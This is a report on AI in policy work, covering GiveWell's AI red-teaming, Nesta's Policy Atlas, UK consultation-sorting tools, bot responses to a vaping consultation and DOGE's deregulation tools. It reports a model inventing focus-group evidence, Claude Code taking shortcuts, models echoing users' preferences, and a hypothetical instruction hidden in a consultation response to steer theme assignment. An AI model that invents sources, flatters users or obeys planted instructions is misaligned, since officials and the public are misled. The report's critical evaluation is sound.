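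Staff first had ChatGPT 5 Pro search the academic literature on a programme and write an overview of 15 to 20 pages. They then gave a model this overview, GiveWell's report on the programme and internal papers such as grant documents. They told the model to write 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. They also asked it what someone from the target community would say about why the programme won't work. GiveWell developed these instructions by trial and error and doesn't know which parts helped.

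Researchers, including those who work on the programmes, then picked out the criticisms worth pursuing.

| Programme | Criticisms | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine for children | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
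| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the criticisms were useful. By December 2025, its informal impression was that newer models had raised this to around 30%, but staff hadn't retested systematically. Excluding the seasonal medicine, for which the number of criticisms is unclear, 14 of about 85 criticisms were worth pursuing, and only six of those (7% of the total) were new to staff. Staff already knew about the other eight but hadn't included them in the documents they gave the models, so those eight still show that a model can find real problems.

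### Useful points and invented evidence

One of the most useful criticisms concerned GiveWell's malnutrition estimate, which relies on children's weight before and after treatment. Programmes weigh children at admission, when they are at their worst, so some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agrees that this probably inflates its estimate, though the estimate also leaves out benefits such as antibiotics and medical referrals.

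The criticism of the bed net research was that better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria that researchers credit to the nets. The charity's staff found this plausible but not straightforward. A net might cut mosquito bites from 12 a night to 3 in a poor house and from 3 to none in a good one, and staff don't know which change prevents more deaths. They worry more broadly that 18 of the 23 studies in the review they rely on took place before 2000, and houses, mosquitoes and bedtimes have changed since. They plan to check whether their adjustment for these changes is large enough.

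Another new point, which GiveWell hadn't modelled, was that false positives matter more where syphilis is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pregnant women have syphilis, and a test detects all 100 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 495 false positives, so 83% of the women who test positive don't have syphilis. If 10% of the women had syphilis, the figure would be 31%.

Some sound criticisms came with invented evidence. A model warned that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. Staff found no trace of them, and the model couldn't support the claim when asked. Staff still plan to raise the concern with officials, because it could be true even if the focus groups never took place.

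The models also criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use, and estimated reductions in cost-effectiveness, such as 15–25%, without a solid basis. The literature search found syphilis studies that staff hadn't seen, but missed others that staff found in their own later review. According to GiveWell, models didn't help filter their own output.

GiveWell concluded that the method works best on topics with plenty of research its staff haven't yet read, such as syphilis, and adds little on bed nets, which they have studied closely. The table supports this only weakly, since the method produced two new points on syphilis and one on bed nets.

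### What a useful point costs

For each programme, the process took about 75 minutes of staff time, 15 to set up and 60 to review the output. If a model produces 30 criticisms and 20% are useful, the cost of each useful one is:

75 minutes ÷ (30 × 0.20) = 12.5 minutes

This allows two minutes to review each criticism, which is enough to reject an obvious misunderstanding but not to check a claim about malaria. GiveWell's own results were less favourable. Six programmes at 75 minutes each come to 450 minutes, or about 26 minutes for each of the 17 useful points and 75 minutes for each of the six new ones.

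Investigating a point usually costs far more than finding it. Suppose a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, and each useful point takes 12.5 minutes of filtering to find and eight hours to investigate. Fifty points would then cost about $25,000. If just one of them leads the charity to move $5 million to a programme that does 10% more good per dollar, the gain is worth $500,000, or 20 times the cost. If the charity moved only $50,000, the gain would be $5,000, a fifth of the cost.

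Real objections vary enormously in value. In 2023, according to GiveWell's newsletter, a team of its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks criticising the case for each of its four top charities. They found four mistakes and ten subjects that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that this led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million. One mistake, relying on a single source for how common a disease is, accounts for $48 million of the combined $57 million. The average cost of a useful point is therefore a poor guide to the value of a list, which depends mostly on whether it contains an objection like that one.

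A researcher could instead spend the same 75 minutes reading the literature. Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, said the charity hadn't rigorously compared the two uses of time. His sense was that the models were worth using on less-studied programmes but not on bed nets or vaccinations.

### Was the workflow to blame?

A forum post from 2026, *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, argues that GiveWell got poor results because it gave one model too much to do at once. Its author built a six-stage alternative:

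1. A model divides the programme into topics.
2. Separate models look for problems in one topic each, with notes on the data GiveWell uses and the adjustments it already makes.
3. A verifier checks every source and factual claim.
4. A program changes numbers in GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each problem would matter.
5. A pair of models challenges the remaining criticisms.
6. A final model combines the results.

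The pipeline's design addresses each of the failures GiveWell reported. On water chlorination, the pipeline produced 31 criticisms and kept 28, for about $30 in computing costs. The post compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%, but GiveWell's figure is the share of criticisms its researchers thought useful, while the 90% is the share that passed the pipeline's own model-based filters. The author acknowledges that these filters may be too permissive.

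The post also reports that the pipeline's output contained no invented evidence, which is plausible because the pipeline checks sources before a person sees them. But one reader pointed out that the pipeline used Claude and GiveWell's baseline used ChatGPT, so the change of model could explain some of the improvement. Another asked whether GiveWell's analysis had leaked into the results. One of the pipeline's four most important findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, was already in GiveWell's published AI output, though without a verified source.

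Nobody appears to have scored the pipeline's output independently. A fair test would be to run both workflows on the same model, mix the criticisms together and have GiveWell's researchers rate them without knowing which workflow each came from.

Phillips replied that GiveWell had since built its own system of several models, most of them playing different kinds of critic, and that it worked better than the first version. He gave no figures. Thorne and colleagues found that five reviewing roles were no better than a single reading of a grant application, so the improvement may come more from the system's quality checks or from newer models than from the roles.

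### Finding errors in spreadsheets

By August 2026, GiveWell had trained a model to look for errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, which estimate how much good a programme does per dollar. With human oversight, the model catches mistakes that staff used to find through tedious checking. GiveWell reported "more limited success" with the broader task of having models criticise its research.

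The difference makes sense because a person can usually confirm a spreadsheet error quickly. Suppose the council's congestion charge applies only on weekdays, but its spreadsheet multiplies the daily income by 365 instead of 260. This overstates annual income by 40%, and anyone who looks at the formula can see the mistake. But checking the formulas can't establish whether drivers will switch to the ring road, so a spreadsheet with no errors could still be based on a wrong assumption about that.

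GiveWell hasn't said how many errors the model finds or misses. GiveWell's most complex spreadsheets have more than 1,500 lines and ten tabs, and Phillips said that in earlier attempts to convert them into databases, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, took shortcuts or ran out of room. An office could measure the miss rate by planting 20 errors in an old spreadsheet and counting how many the model misses.

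### Policy Atlas

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has built a tool called Policy Atlas that finds evidence on what governments have already tried. An official describes a problem, such as how to get more homes to install heat pumps, and the tool searches an index of more than 400 million academic works and another of more than 20 million policy documents. Language models then screen the results, extract the policies and their outcomes, and produce a summary with citations. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, roughly 100 people in UK government departments had piloted it by September 2026.

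*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that the tool's users included 40 people at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. A research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time on a question about other countries' policies, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This is only one user's experience, but the tool's own developers reported it, and they had little reason to mention the lack of time savings in weighing evidence unless they believed it.

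Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version of the tool in which, besides finding evidence, a model rated each policy from 1 to 5 for strength of evidence and again for predicted impact. But the impact scale ran from speculative claims (1) to strong causal evidence (5), so a policy with a tiny but well-proven effect could get a higher impact score than one with a large but less certain effect.

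The developers later dropped the star rating for evidence because it was inconsistent and users couldn't tell where it came from. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes the replacement, in which a model uses a document's title and abstract to classify it, for example as a systematic review or an expert opinion. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score and take off points for small samples in causal studies. The developers tested the classification on 90 examples that people had labelled.

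An official can see and dispute a category much more easily than a star rating. But the score still reflects the typical quality of a type of study, so a careless systematic review starts with the same score as a careful one. The starting score is also the same whether a review finds a policy useless or effective, so a busy reader could mistake strong evidence *about* a policy for strong evidence *for* it.

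A search can influence a decision even without scores. A former adviser to the prime minister told Nesta that it would be useful to see the evidence before commissioning work from a department. A policy that the search misses at that stage may get no further attention. Nesta plans to add options appraisal and value-for-money analysis, which would bring the tool closer to judging policies. Nesta said early on that it needed to compare the tool's conclusions with experts' policy reviews, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison.

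### Asking for objections instead of a verdict

If the council asks a model for objections to its congestion charge, the model might say that the charge will ruin a covered market that in fact closed years ago. An officer can cross out that objection in a minute. If the officer instead asks whether to introduce the charge and the model says no, the same mistake may have influenced the answer without anyone noticing. The mistake is harder to find in a verdict because the model has combined many claims and weighed them against each other, whereas people can check objections one at a time.

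Missing an objection also does less harm than giving a wrong verdict. It leaves the council no worse off than it was without the model, unless someone treats the model's list of objections as complete. There is a real risk of that, particularly since models rarely oppose a proposal outright when they comment on draft rules.

Some problems with a survey aren't recorded in any document. GiveWell sent researchers to follow survey workers in Uganda and Nigeria, who worked long days under time pressure. In those conditions, workers are more likely to skip homes that are hard to reach, which are also the homes a health programme is most likely to miss. The survey would then overstate how many people the programme reached. A model could suggest this possibility, but researchers had to visit to observe the working conditions.

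Asking models for weaknesses also produces a one-sided list. All six new criticisms in GiveWell's pilot, as the models framed them, suggested that a programme does less good than the charity believed. The human exercise in 2023 found errors in both directions. For example, GiveWell learned that it had been substantially underestimating malaria in Chad, and directed more than $29 million to programmes there. An office that asks only what is wrong with a proposal will tend to reject good ones, so it should also ask which benefits the proposal understates and what the objections to doing nothing are.

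## British public consultations: machine sorting and automated responses

Objections to a proposal can also come from the public, often in greater numbers than officials can read. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025). They work at the Incubator for AI, a government team that built Consult, a tool that sorts the responses but doesn't rate the proposals. In a consultation on the council's congestion charge, Consult could count how many people worried about the cost to carers, but it wouldn't assess whether they were right. The count would still affect what councillors hear about the charge, and sorting the responses takes some judgment.

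### How Consult sorts responses

DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the UK's technology department, describes the steps in the version of May 2025, which used GPT-4o:

1. The model adds background to the consultation question.
2. It classifies each written response as for or against the proposal.
3. It lists the topics that come up in each batch of responses.
4. It merges similar topics into a much shorter list.
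5. It rewords any topic that implies a position, so that the list is neutral.
6. It assigns each response to one or more topics, or to none.

Before the last step, officials review the list and can add, merge, split or rename themes. They can also correct the assignments afterwards.

The number of themes on the list affects which concerns look common. Suppose 900 people tell the council that the charge would be unfair to them because of their age, disability, pregnancy or religion. As a single theme, this might be the most common objection. Split into four themes of 225, it would rank below a complaint about the ring road from 400 people. Both lists would be accurate, but a minister who read only the top three themes would get a different impression from each. Officials in Scotland split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each because they needed the detail for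 their decisions. Turobov and Coyle faced the same kind of choice when they merged themes from UN documents.

Neutral wording also loses information. A theme called "level of the charge" could include both people who think £8 is too much and people who think it is too little. The classification in step 2 only partly separates them, because someone can support the scheme and still object to the price.

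### The Scottish trial

The first live test used a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox and lip fillers. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four officials reviewed the list of themes, and six then checked the themes that Consult had assigned to each response. They left the assigned themes unchanged for 60% of the responses.

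Makinson and colleagues summarise the results with an F1 score, which compares Consult's themes with those the official approved. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the official keeps both and adds C. Consult's precision is 1 because the official approved every theme it assigned. Its recall is 0.67 because it found two of the three approved themes.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.8

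The average score was 0.76. Since an unchanged response scores 1, the 40% that officials changed must have averaged roughly 0.4, so when officials disagreed with the tool, they often disagreed a lot. A response would score 0.4 if, for example, Consult assigned A and B but the official wanted A, C and D.

The developers argue that the order of the themes matters more than the exact counts, and describe Consult's rankings as nearly identical to the officials'. Most themes moved by about one place or less. But on the question with the fewest themes, the corrections reversed the top two. Consult's first theme fell from 318 responses to 250, and its second rose from 277 to 329. Any decent summary would have mentioned both themes, but one based on Consult's counts would have named the wrong one as "the most common concern". On four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places.

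Consult also often failed to flag arguments that weren't on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times in the officials' corrected version. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so the tool had labelled responses with an unlisted reason as giving none. Some of the "Other" labels that officials added were mistakes, or a way to record general disapproval.

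Missing an unusual argument can be worse than miscounting a common one. One engineer's warning that the council's cameras can't read dirty number plates may be more useful than 2,000 complaints about cost, but it would come last in a ranking of themes by frequency. Departments partly deal with this by reading responses from organisations separately, though they would still rely on the tool to pick out the warning if the engineer wrote as a private individual.

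The officials edited the list of themes over several rounds and said it never got easier. Afterwards they thought they should have changed less, because most of the arguments they had marked "Other" were in the longer list that Consult produced before merging themes. That is a reason for officials to start their editing from the longer list.

### Does Consult agree with people as well as they agree with each other?

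Human reviewers also disagree about how to sort responses, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. Two people checked each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one person checked each of 70,738 in the second. The table compares F1 scores from this and other tests. Some rows give two scores for Consult because it was compared with two sets of reviewers.

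| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816, second phase | 0.710, first phase |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second phase | 0.86 | not reported |

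The Incubator for AI concludes from the disability benefits test that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's answer before they gave their own, which favours the tool. If two officials each keep its answer on 80% of responses and make their own changes to the rest, each agrees with the tool 80% of the time. If they work independently, they both keep its answer on only 64% of responses (0.8 × 0.8), so they will agree with each other on little more than that. The tool would have the higher agreement rate even if the officials had kept many of its answers because they were in a hurry.

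The two scores also come from different phases. Policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the phases, and clearer themes could have made it easier for everyone to agree. Consult's score for responses from a campaign website roughly doubled to 0.86 in the second phase, but the reviewers weren't compared with each other again, so it is unknown whether their score would have doubled too. The low scores in the first phase show that the reviewers weren't approving whatever they saw.

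An early test described in DSIT's record used a more independent standard, the themes that a senior adviser judged right for 600 responses. Two other advisers who sorted the same responses matched those themes 70% to 73% of the time, and Consult matched them 62% of the time. Consult took three minutes instead of six hours, and it didn't skip responses or misplace labels, errors that occurred in about 2.5% of the advisers' work. Later versions may well be more accurate, but we can't tell by how much from the disability benefits test.

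That test gives some reassurance about fairness. Reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who didn't. They marked 4.4% of responses in each group as raising something outside the list.

The Department for Transport developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, used two kinds of test. In the blind test, the evaluators compared the tool's results with an analysis by people who hadn't seen them. In a live pilot, officials saw and corrected the tool's work, as in the Consult trials. The department concluded that the tool is accurate and saves considerable time and money. Running both tests is a good design because a much better result in the live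 pilot than in the blind test may reflect officials' reluctance to overrule the tool.

### The water review

Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales. The commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* reports that it received over 50,000 responses between February and April 2025. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits the tool with helping speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

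If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts spent about 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish officials' typical pace of 23 seconds, they could have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7%. This fits a plan the UK government had announced in May 2025. In major consultations, officials would stop reviewing every response individually but would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them.

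The government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures measure different things, because Consult had two chances to agree and each group had one.

Suppose there were 100 responses and "agreed" means that both sides chose exactly the same themes. The two groups agreed on 55 responses and differed on 45. Consult matched at least one group on 83. It can match just one group only where the groups differ, so there are two extreme cases:

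- Consult matched both groups on 55 responses and one group on 28. Its average agreement with a single group is 55 + 28 ÷ 2 = 69%.
- Consult matched both groups on 38 responses and one group on 45. Its average agreement with a single group is 38 + 45 ÷ 2 = 60.5%.

A fair comparison therefore puts Consult at 60.5% to 69% and the experts at 55%, a lead of 5.5 to 14 percentage points instead of 28. A third group of experts that agreed with each of the other two 55% of the time could also have scored up to 77.5% on the government's measure, which counts a match with at least one group.

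The F1 scores for the water review support the same conclusion. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government put these respectable results in its notes to editors, but they would have made a better headline figure.

### The case for machine sorting

The government estimates that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. Without such a tool, departments often pay contractors or base the list of themes on a sample of responses, whereas Consult looks for themes in every response. Officials in the Scottish trial thought that this reduced the influence of their own expectations, and that the time saved let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy.

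Sorting errors are also easier to find than errors in a verdict on a proposal. An official who doubts that 300 people mentioned safety can open the list and read what they wrote. For this task, a tool that is about as consistent as people and far quicker is worth having, provided that someone checks its sorting.

### Automated responses to the vaping consultation

While officials were developing tools to read consultation responses, they were also receiving responses sent by software. In October 2023, the health department opened a consultation on its plan for a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The department received 118,756 responses and judged that 90,835 (76%) came from bots, or automated programs. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) says these responses didn't fit the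 path a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They obtained the content of the flagged responses through a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their paper the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation.

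None of the 90,835 flagged responses contained written text, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study. All but two answered only three questions; the consultation had 71, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*. More than 99.9% of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

Some newspaper and website articles, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026), called the senders AI bots. The study doesn't identify the technology. A short script that repeatedly ticks the same boxes could have submitted these responses, so the case is not evidence that anyone used a language model.

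Excluding the responses flagged as bots, 79.6% supported the restrictions, but 81.3% would have opposed them if every response had been counted. If nearly all the genuine respondents answered that question, about 16,500 undetected bots would have produced a tie, so the department had to catch more than four in five of the bots to get the majority right.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification because the department refused to release the underlying technical data. They also couldn't establish who sent the responses, although they think the scale and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign. The government excluded the flagged responses and went ahead with the ban on disposable vapes.

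### Writing for a machine reader

The bots sent no text, so a tool like Consult would have had nothing to sort. A language model could now write text for each response at very little cost. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* reports that bots infiltrated a survey about a hangar fire in California and gave coherent answers to open questions, unlike the bots in earlier research.

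Officials and researchers have often recognised campaigns by their repeated wording. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported on a study that found text from an industry-led campaign's template in 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian consultation. If each supporter or bot uses a language model to rewrite the template, checking for repeated wording will miss most of the resulting submissions.

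Consult could then amplify the campaign. It builds its list of themes from all the responses, so 5,000 differently worded letters about illegal vape sales could create a theme and put it at the top of the list. One response can also belong to several themes, so a letter that briefly mentions six concerns could count towards six themes, while a careful letter about one problem counts towards one. Unlike model judges, which sometimes reward skilful rhetoric, Consult does not score responses for quality, so a campaign would gain more by covering many subjects than by arguing any of them well.

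Someone could also hide an instruction in a response, asking the model to assign it to a particular theme. The risks in DSIT's record include bias, specialist language and legal concerns, but not deliberate manipulation by respondents. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well Consult resists such manipulation. The developers could test this by adding 500 machine-written letters to an old consultation and measuring how much the themes and their order change.

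Honest respondents may adapt too. A charity that knows a machine will read its supporters' letters first might tell supporters to use the consultation's terms and to list every concern, however minor. The letters would be easier to sort, but officials would learn less about which concerns matter most.

### Screening out bots without losing people

The vaping bots were easy to detect partly because they were crude. A better program would follow the form in order, answer most questions and use many internet addresses. The vaping bots skipped almost every question, but the suspected bots in *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* left only 5% of answers blank, compared with 13% for probable humans. A filter for skipped questions would catch the first group but miss the second.

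Screening out fraudulent responses also requires data about respondents. The Irish Times reported in *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) that Ireland's health department couldn't identify any response to its vaping consultation as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information. According to the headline, the government was also told that a vaping firm had offered people financial incentives to respond. Verifying that respondents are human would not reveal such incentives.

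Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes the study's researchers, who warn that consultations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk. A smaller public body, such as a city council that expects 3,000 responses about its congestion charge, could probably not afford a team to look for bots, and a few thousand fake responses would outnumber those from residents.

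Maani and Gilmore suggest that limiting the number of responses from one internet address, or adding puzzles that are hard for software, could deter automated campaigns. But an address limit could block people who share a library's connection, and a puzzle could put off someone with poor eyesight. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

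Accusing respondents of being bots can also be a way to dismiss them. An opinion piece in The Critic describes a dispute over an EU consultation about taxing vapes, in which one commentator suggested that the European Commission disregard the results. Within hours, journalists from a harm reduction website published an analysis they had worked on for weeks. Using language models, they had found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. The piece takes the vapers' side, and a lack of repetition is weaker evidence now that software can reword text, but a government still shouldn't discard thousands of responses on suspicion alone.

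A better way to reduce the incentive to cheat is to give the totals less weight. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so even the genuine responses don't represent the population. In the vaping consultation, 16% of the English respondents lived in the South West, which has about 10% of England's population. A poll of a representative sample measures public support better, and the health department's report cites one on other vaping measures. Officials can instead use the consultation to find arguments and practical problems. Sending an argument 5,000 times doesn't make it stronger, but it can make other arguments harder to find.

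### What the public might accept

The Department for Transport began work on its tool after research into public views on using AI to analyse consultations, which it says influenced the tool's design and evaluation. Officials can see and change the tool's results, and the department checked whether the tool was less accurate on responses from people with protected characteristics and published its findings. These measures are sensible, but they don't fully satisfy someone who writes to the government and expects a person to read the response. In its record, DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about whether a department that relies on AI has properly read and considered every response.

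A department could meet part of that expectation by stating in advance what a machine will do and how many responses officials will read in full. It should choose some of those responses at random and include plenty that the tool labelled "Other" or "No reason given", since the Scottish trial found many of the tool's mistakes under those labels.

Openness about screening is harder, because a detailed account of how a department detects bots would help the next campaign avoid detection. But if the method is secret, the public has to trust the department about which responses were fake, even when removing them turns a large majority against its policy into a large majority in favour, as happened with disposable vapes. A department could instead let independent researchers examine the technical data in confidence and publish their conclusions.

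## US agencies that used models to decide what to cut

Consult sorts public responses to a proposal, and officials make the decision. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, went further in 2025 and used language models to pick out federal rules to repeal and humanities grants to cancel. Elon Musk ran DOGE until May of that year.

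### The deregulation tool

In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained slides describing a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations to find those that the law no longer required, according to an extract in The Jackpot's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. DOGE estimated that about 100,000 could be eliminated, mostly through automated analysis with some feedback from staff. It made this estimate before the tool had assessed most of the rules, so the figure was closer to a target than a finding. The deadline was January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's second inauguration, according to News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*.

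Documents from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) give more detail. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained them through freedom of information requests, and FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes them. They concern SweetREX, which seems to be the same tool or a version of it. The model would read all of HUD's regulations and recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete" for each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decisions.

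Asking whether the law requires a rule is a reasonable way to find obsolete rules, such as those for a programme that Congress has ended, but a poor way to decide which rules are worth having. Suppose a law requires HUD to make sure that the rental homes it funds are safe, and a HUD rule requires a smoke alarm on every floor. The law never mentions smoke alarms, so a model could correctly answer that the law doesn't require this rule. That answer doesn't show how many deaths the alarms prevent or how much they cost landlords.

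The only modification SweetREX could recommend was removing part of a rule. For example, if a reporting form collected the right information too often, the tool could recommend keeping or cutting the form, but not changing "monthly" to "yearly".

HUD staff also received instructions that favoured one answer. The goal was to eliminate provisions that might go beyond what Congress had legislated, and the proposed eliminations were "the default case". Staff who disagreed had to record their objections and reasons in a spreadsheet. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that a model might give DOGE the deregulatory answers it wanted, because models tend to adopt their users' preferences. In Yanjie He's test of policy findings, a mildly leading request did cut models' accuracy by more than half, so the risk is real. But the quoted instructions were for staff, so they don't show what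 the model's prompt contained.

A staff member at an agency that tested the tool said it had made several errors, according to The Daily Beast. TechSpot's headline, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, describes the kind of mistake. A few reported errors and a headline don't establish an error rate. HUD could have measured one with a blind test like the British transport department's, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

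The tool's effects are also unclear. The slides mention only "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD, and a decision could be to keep a section, although The Daily Beast reported that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations. FedScoop's source said the documents don't reveal whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. HUD's inventory of its AI uses doesn't list the tool, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions about it. The slides also credit the tool with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of what it wrote.

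DOGE defended the tool by saying it would automate the slowest steps and leave HUD's staff in control "every step of the way". It claimed the tool would cut the time needed for rulemaking by at least 90% and free lawyers and policy staff for more valuable work. Saving time is a serious argument, because nobody has time to reread all federal regulations. A model that found 5,000 possibly obsolete sections for lawyers to examine would be useful even if half of its suggestions were wrong, but it becomes dangerous when the agency treats those suggestions as decisions unless somebody objects.

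### The humanities grants

DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to flag National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers, research groups and other organisations. The Authors Guild, several other groups and some people who had lost grants sued.

Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour in May 2026. She found the cancellations unconstitutional and found that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The Free Speech Center reports that she also criticised DOGE's use of AI and permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants. Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

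Government lawyers had argued that the cuts were a lawful way to carry out the president's directives, eliminate grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and reduce discretionary spending. When a government changes its priorities, a model can help find the grants affected, but association with DEI is a poor test for it to apply because "associated with" has no clear limit. An invented example is a $60,000 grant to catalogue the letters of Black soldiers from the First World War. One reader would call it DEI because of who wrote the letters, and another would call it ordinary archive work. Reading the application more carefully wouldn't settle the matter, and neither answer helps anyone decide whether the catalogue is worth $60,000.

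A process like these can produce a bad decision because the question was badly posed, because the model answered a good question wrongly, or because a person approved the answer without checking it. In both episodes, the evidence is strongest for a badly posed question. HUD's documents set out a test that useful rules could fail, and the government's own account of the grant cuts relies on a label that doesn't measure a project's value. The only evidence that the deregulation tool gave wrong answers is staff members' reports. HUD's process made careless approval likely, but there is no proof that it happened.

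A more accurate model and more careful checking could have produced a better list of grants, but DOGE would still have lacked the authority to cancel them.

### Why human approval may not catch errors

DOGE relied on human sign-off, meaning that a person had to approve a model's output before it took effect. How much protection this gives depends partly on how much time reviewers have. According to the slides, HUD's 1,083 decisions took less than two weeks. Five lawyers working on nothing else for ten full working days would have had about 22 minutes for each section, and a single lawyer less than four and a half. That might be enough time to approve removing an outdated address, but not to compare a rule on mortgage discrimination with the law behind it and the relevant court decisions.

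Agreeing with the tool also took HUD employees less effort than disagreeing, because they had to write an explanation only if they objected to an elimination. Otherwise they could leave the spreadsheet as it was. If the tool wrongly recommended deleting 100 sections, for example, careful reviewers might catch 70 of the mistakes and hurried ones 20, but in both cases the file would record that a person had approved every deletion.

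An agency could try to protect its staff's judgment by limiting what they may use a model for. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested such limits at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

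The choice of policy barely affected acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

This is mildly reassuring about using a model as a reading aid, but the acceptance rate would also have stayed the same if models had led reviewers to accept 300 bad papers and reject 300 good ones. The experiment didn't give reviewers a model's verdict to approve, so it doesn't measure how readily they would defer to one.

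Reviewers often broke the rules, which should worry a government office more. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about where the limits were.

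These figures come from people who chose to answer, so the true rates may differ. A program that detects machine-written text classed only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, but the result suggests that the survey understates the problem. The reviewers had a strong reason to comply, since the conference rejected the papers of reviewers it caught breaking the policy.

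A HUD lawyer with a hundred sections to approve by evening would face similar pressure, and might paste each recommendation into a chatbot and ask whether it looks right. The human check would then mostly be a second model's opinion. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and over half said they had hidden their use of it.

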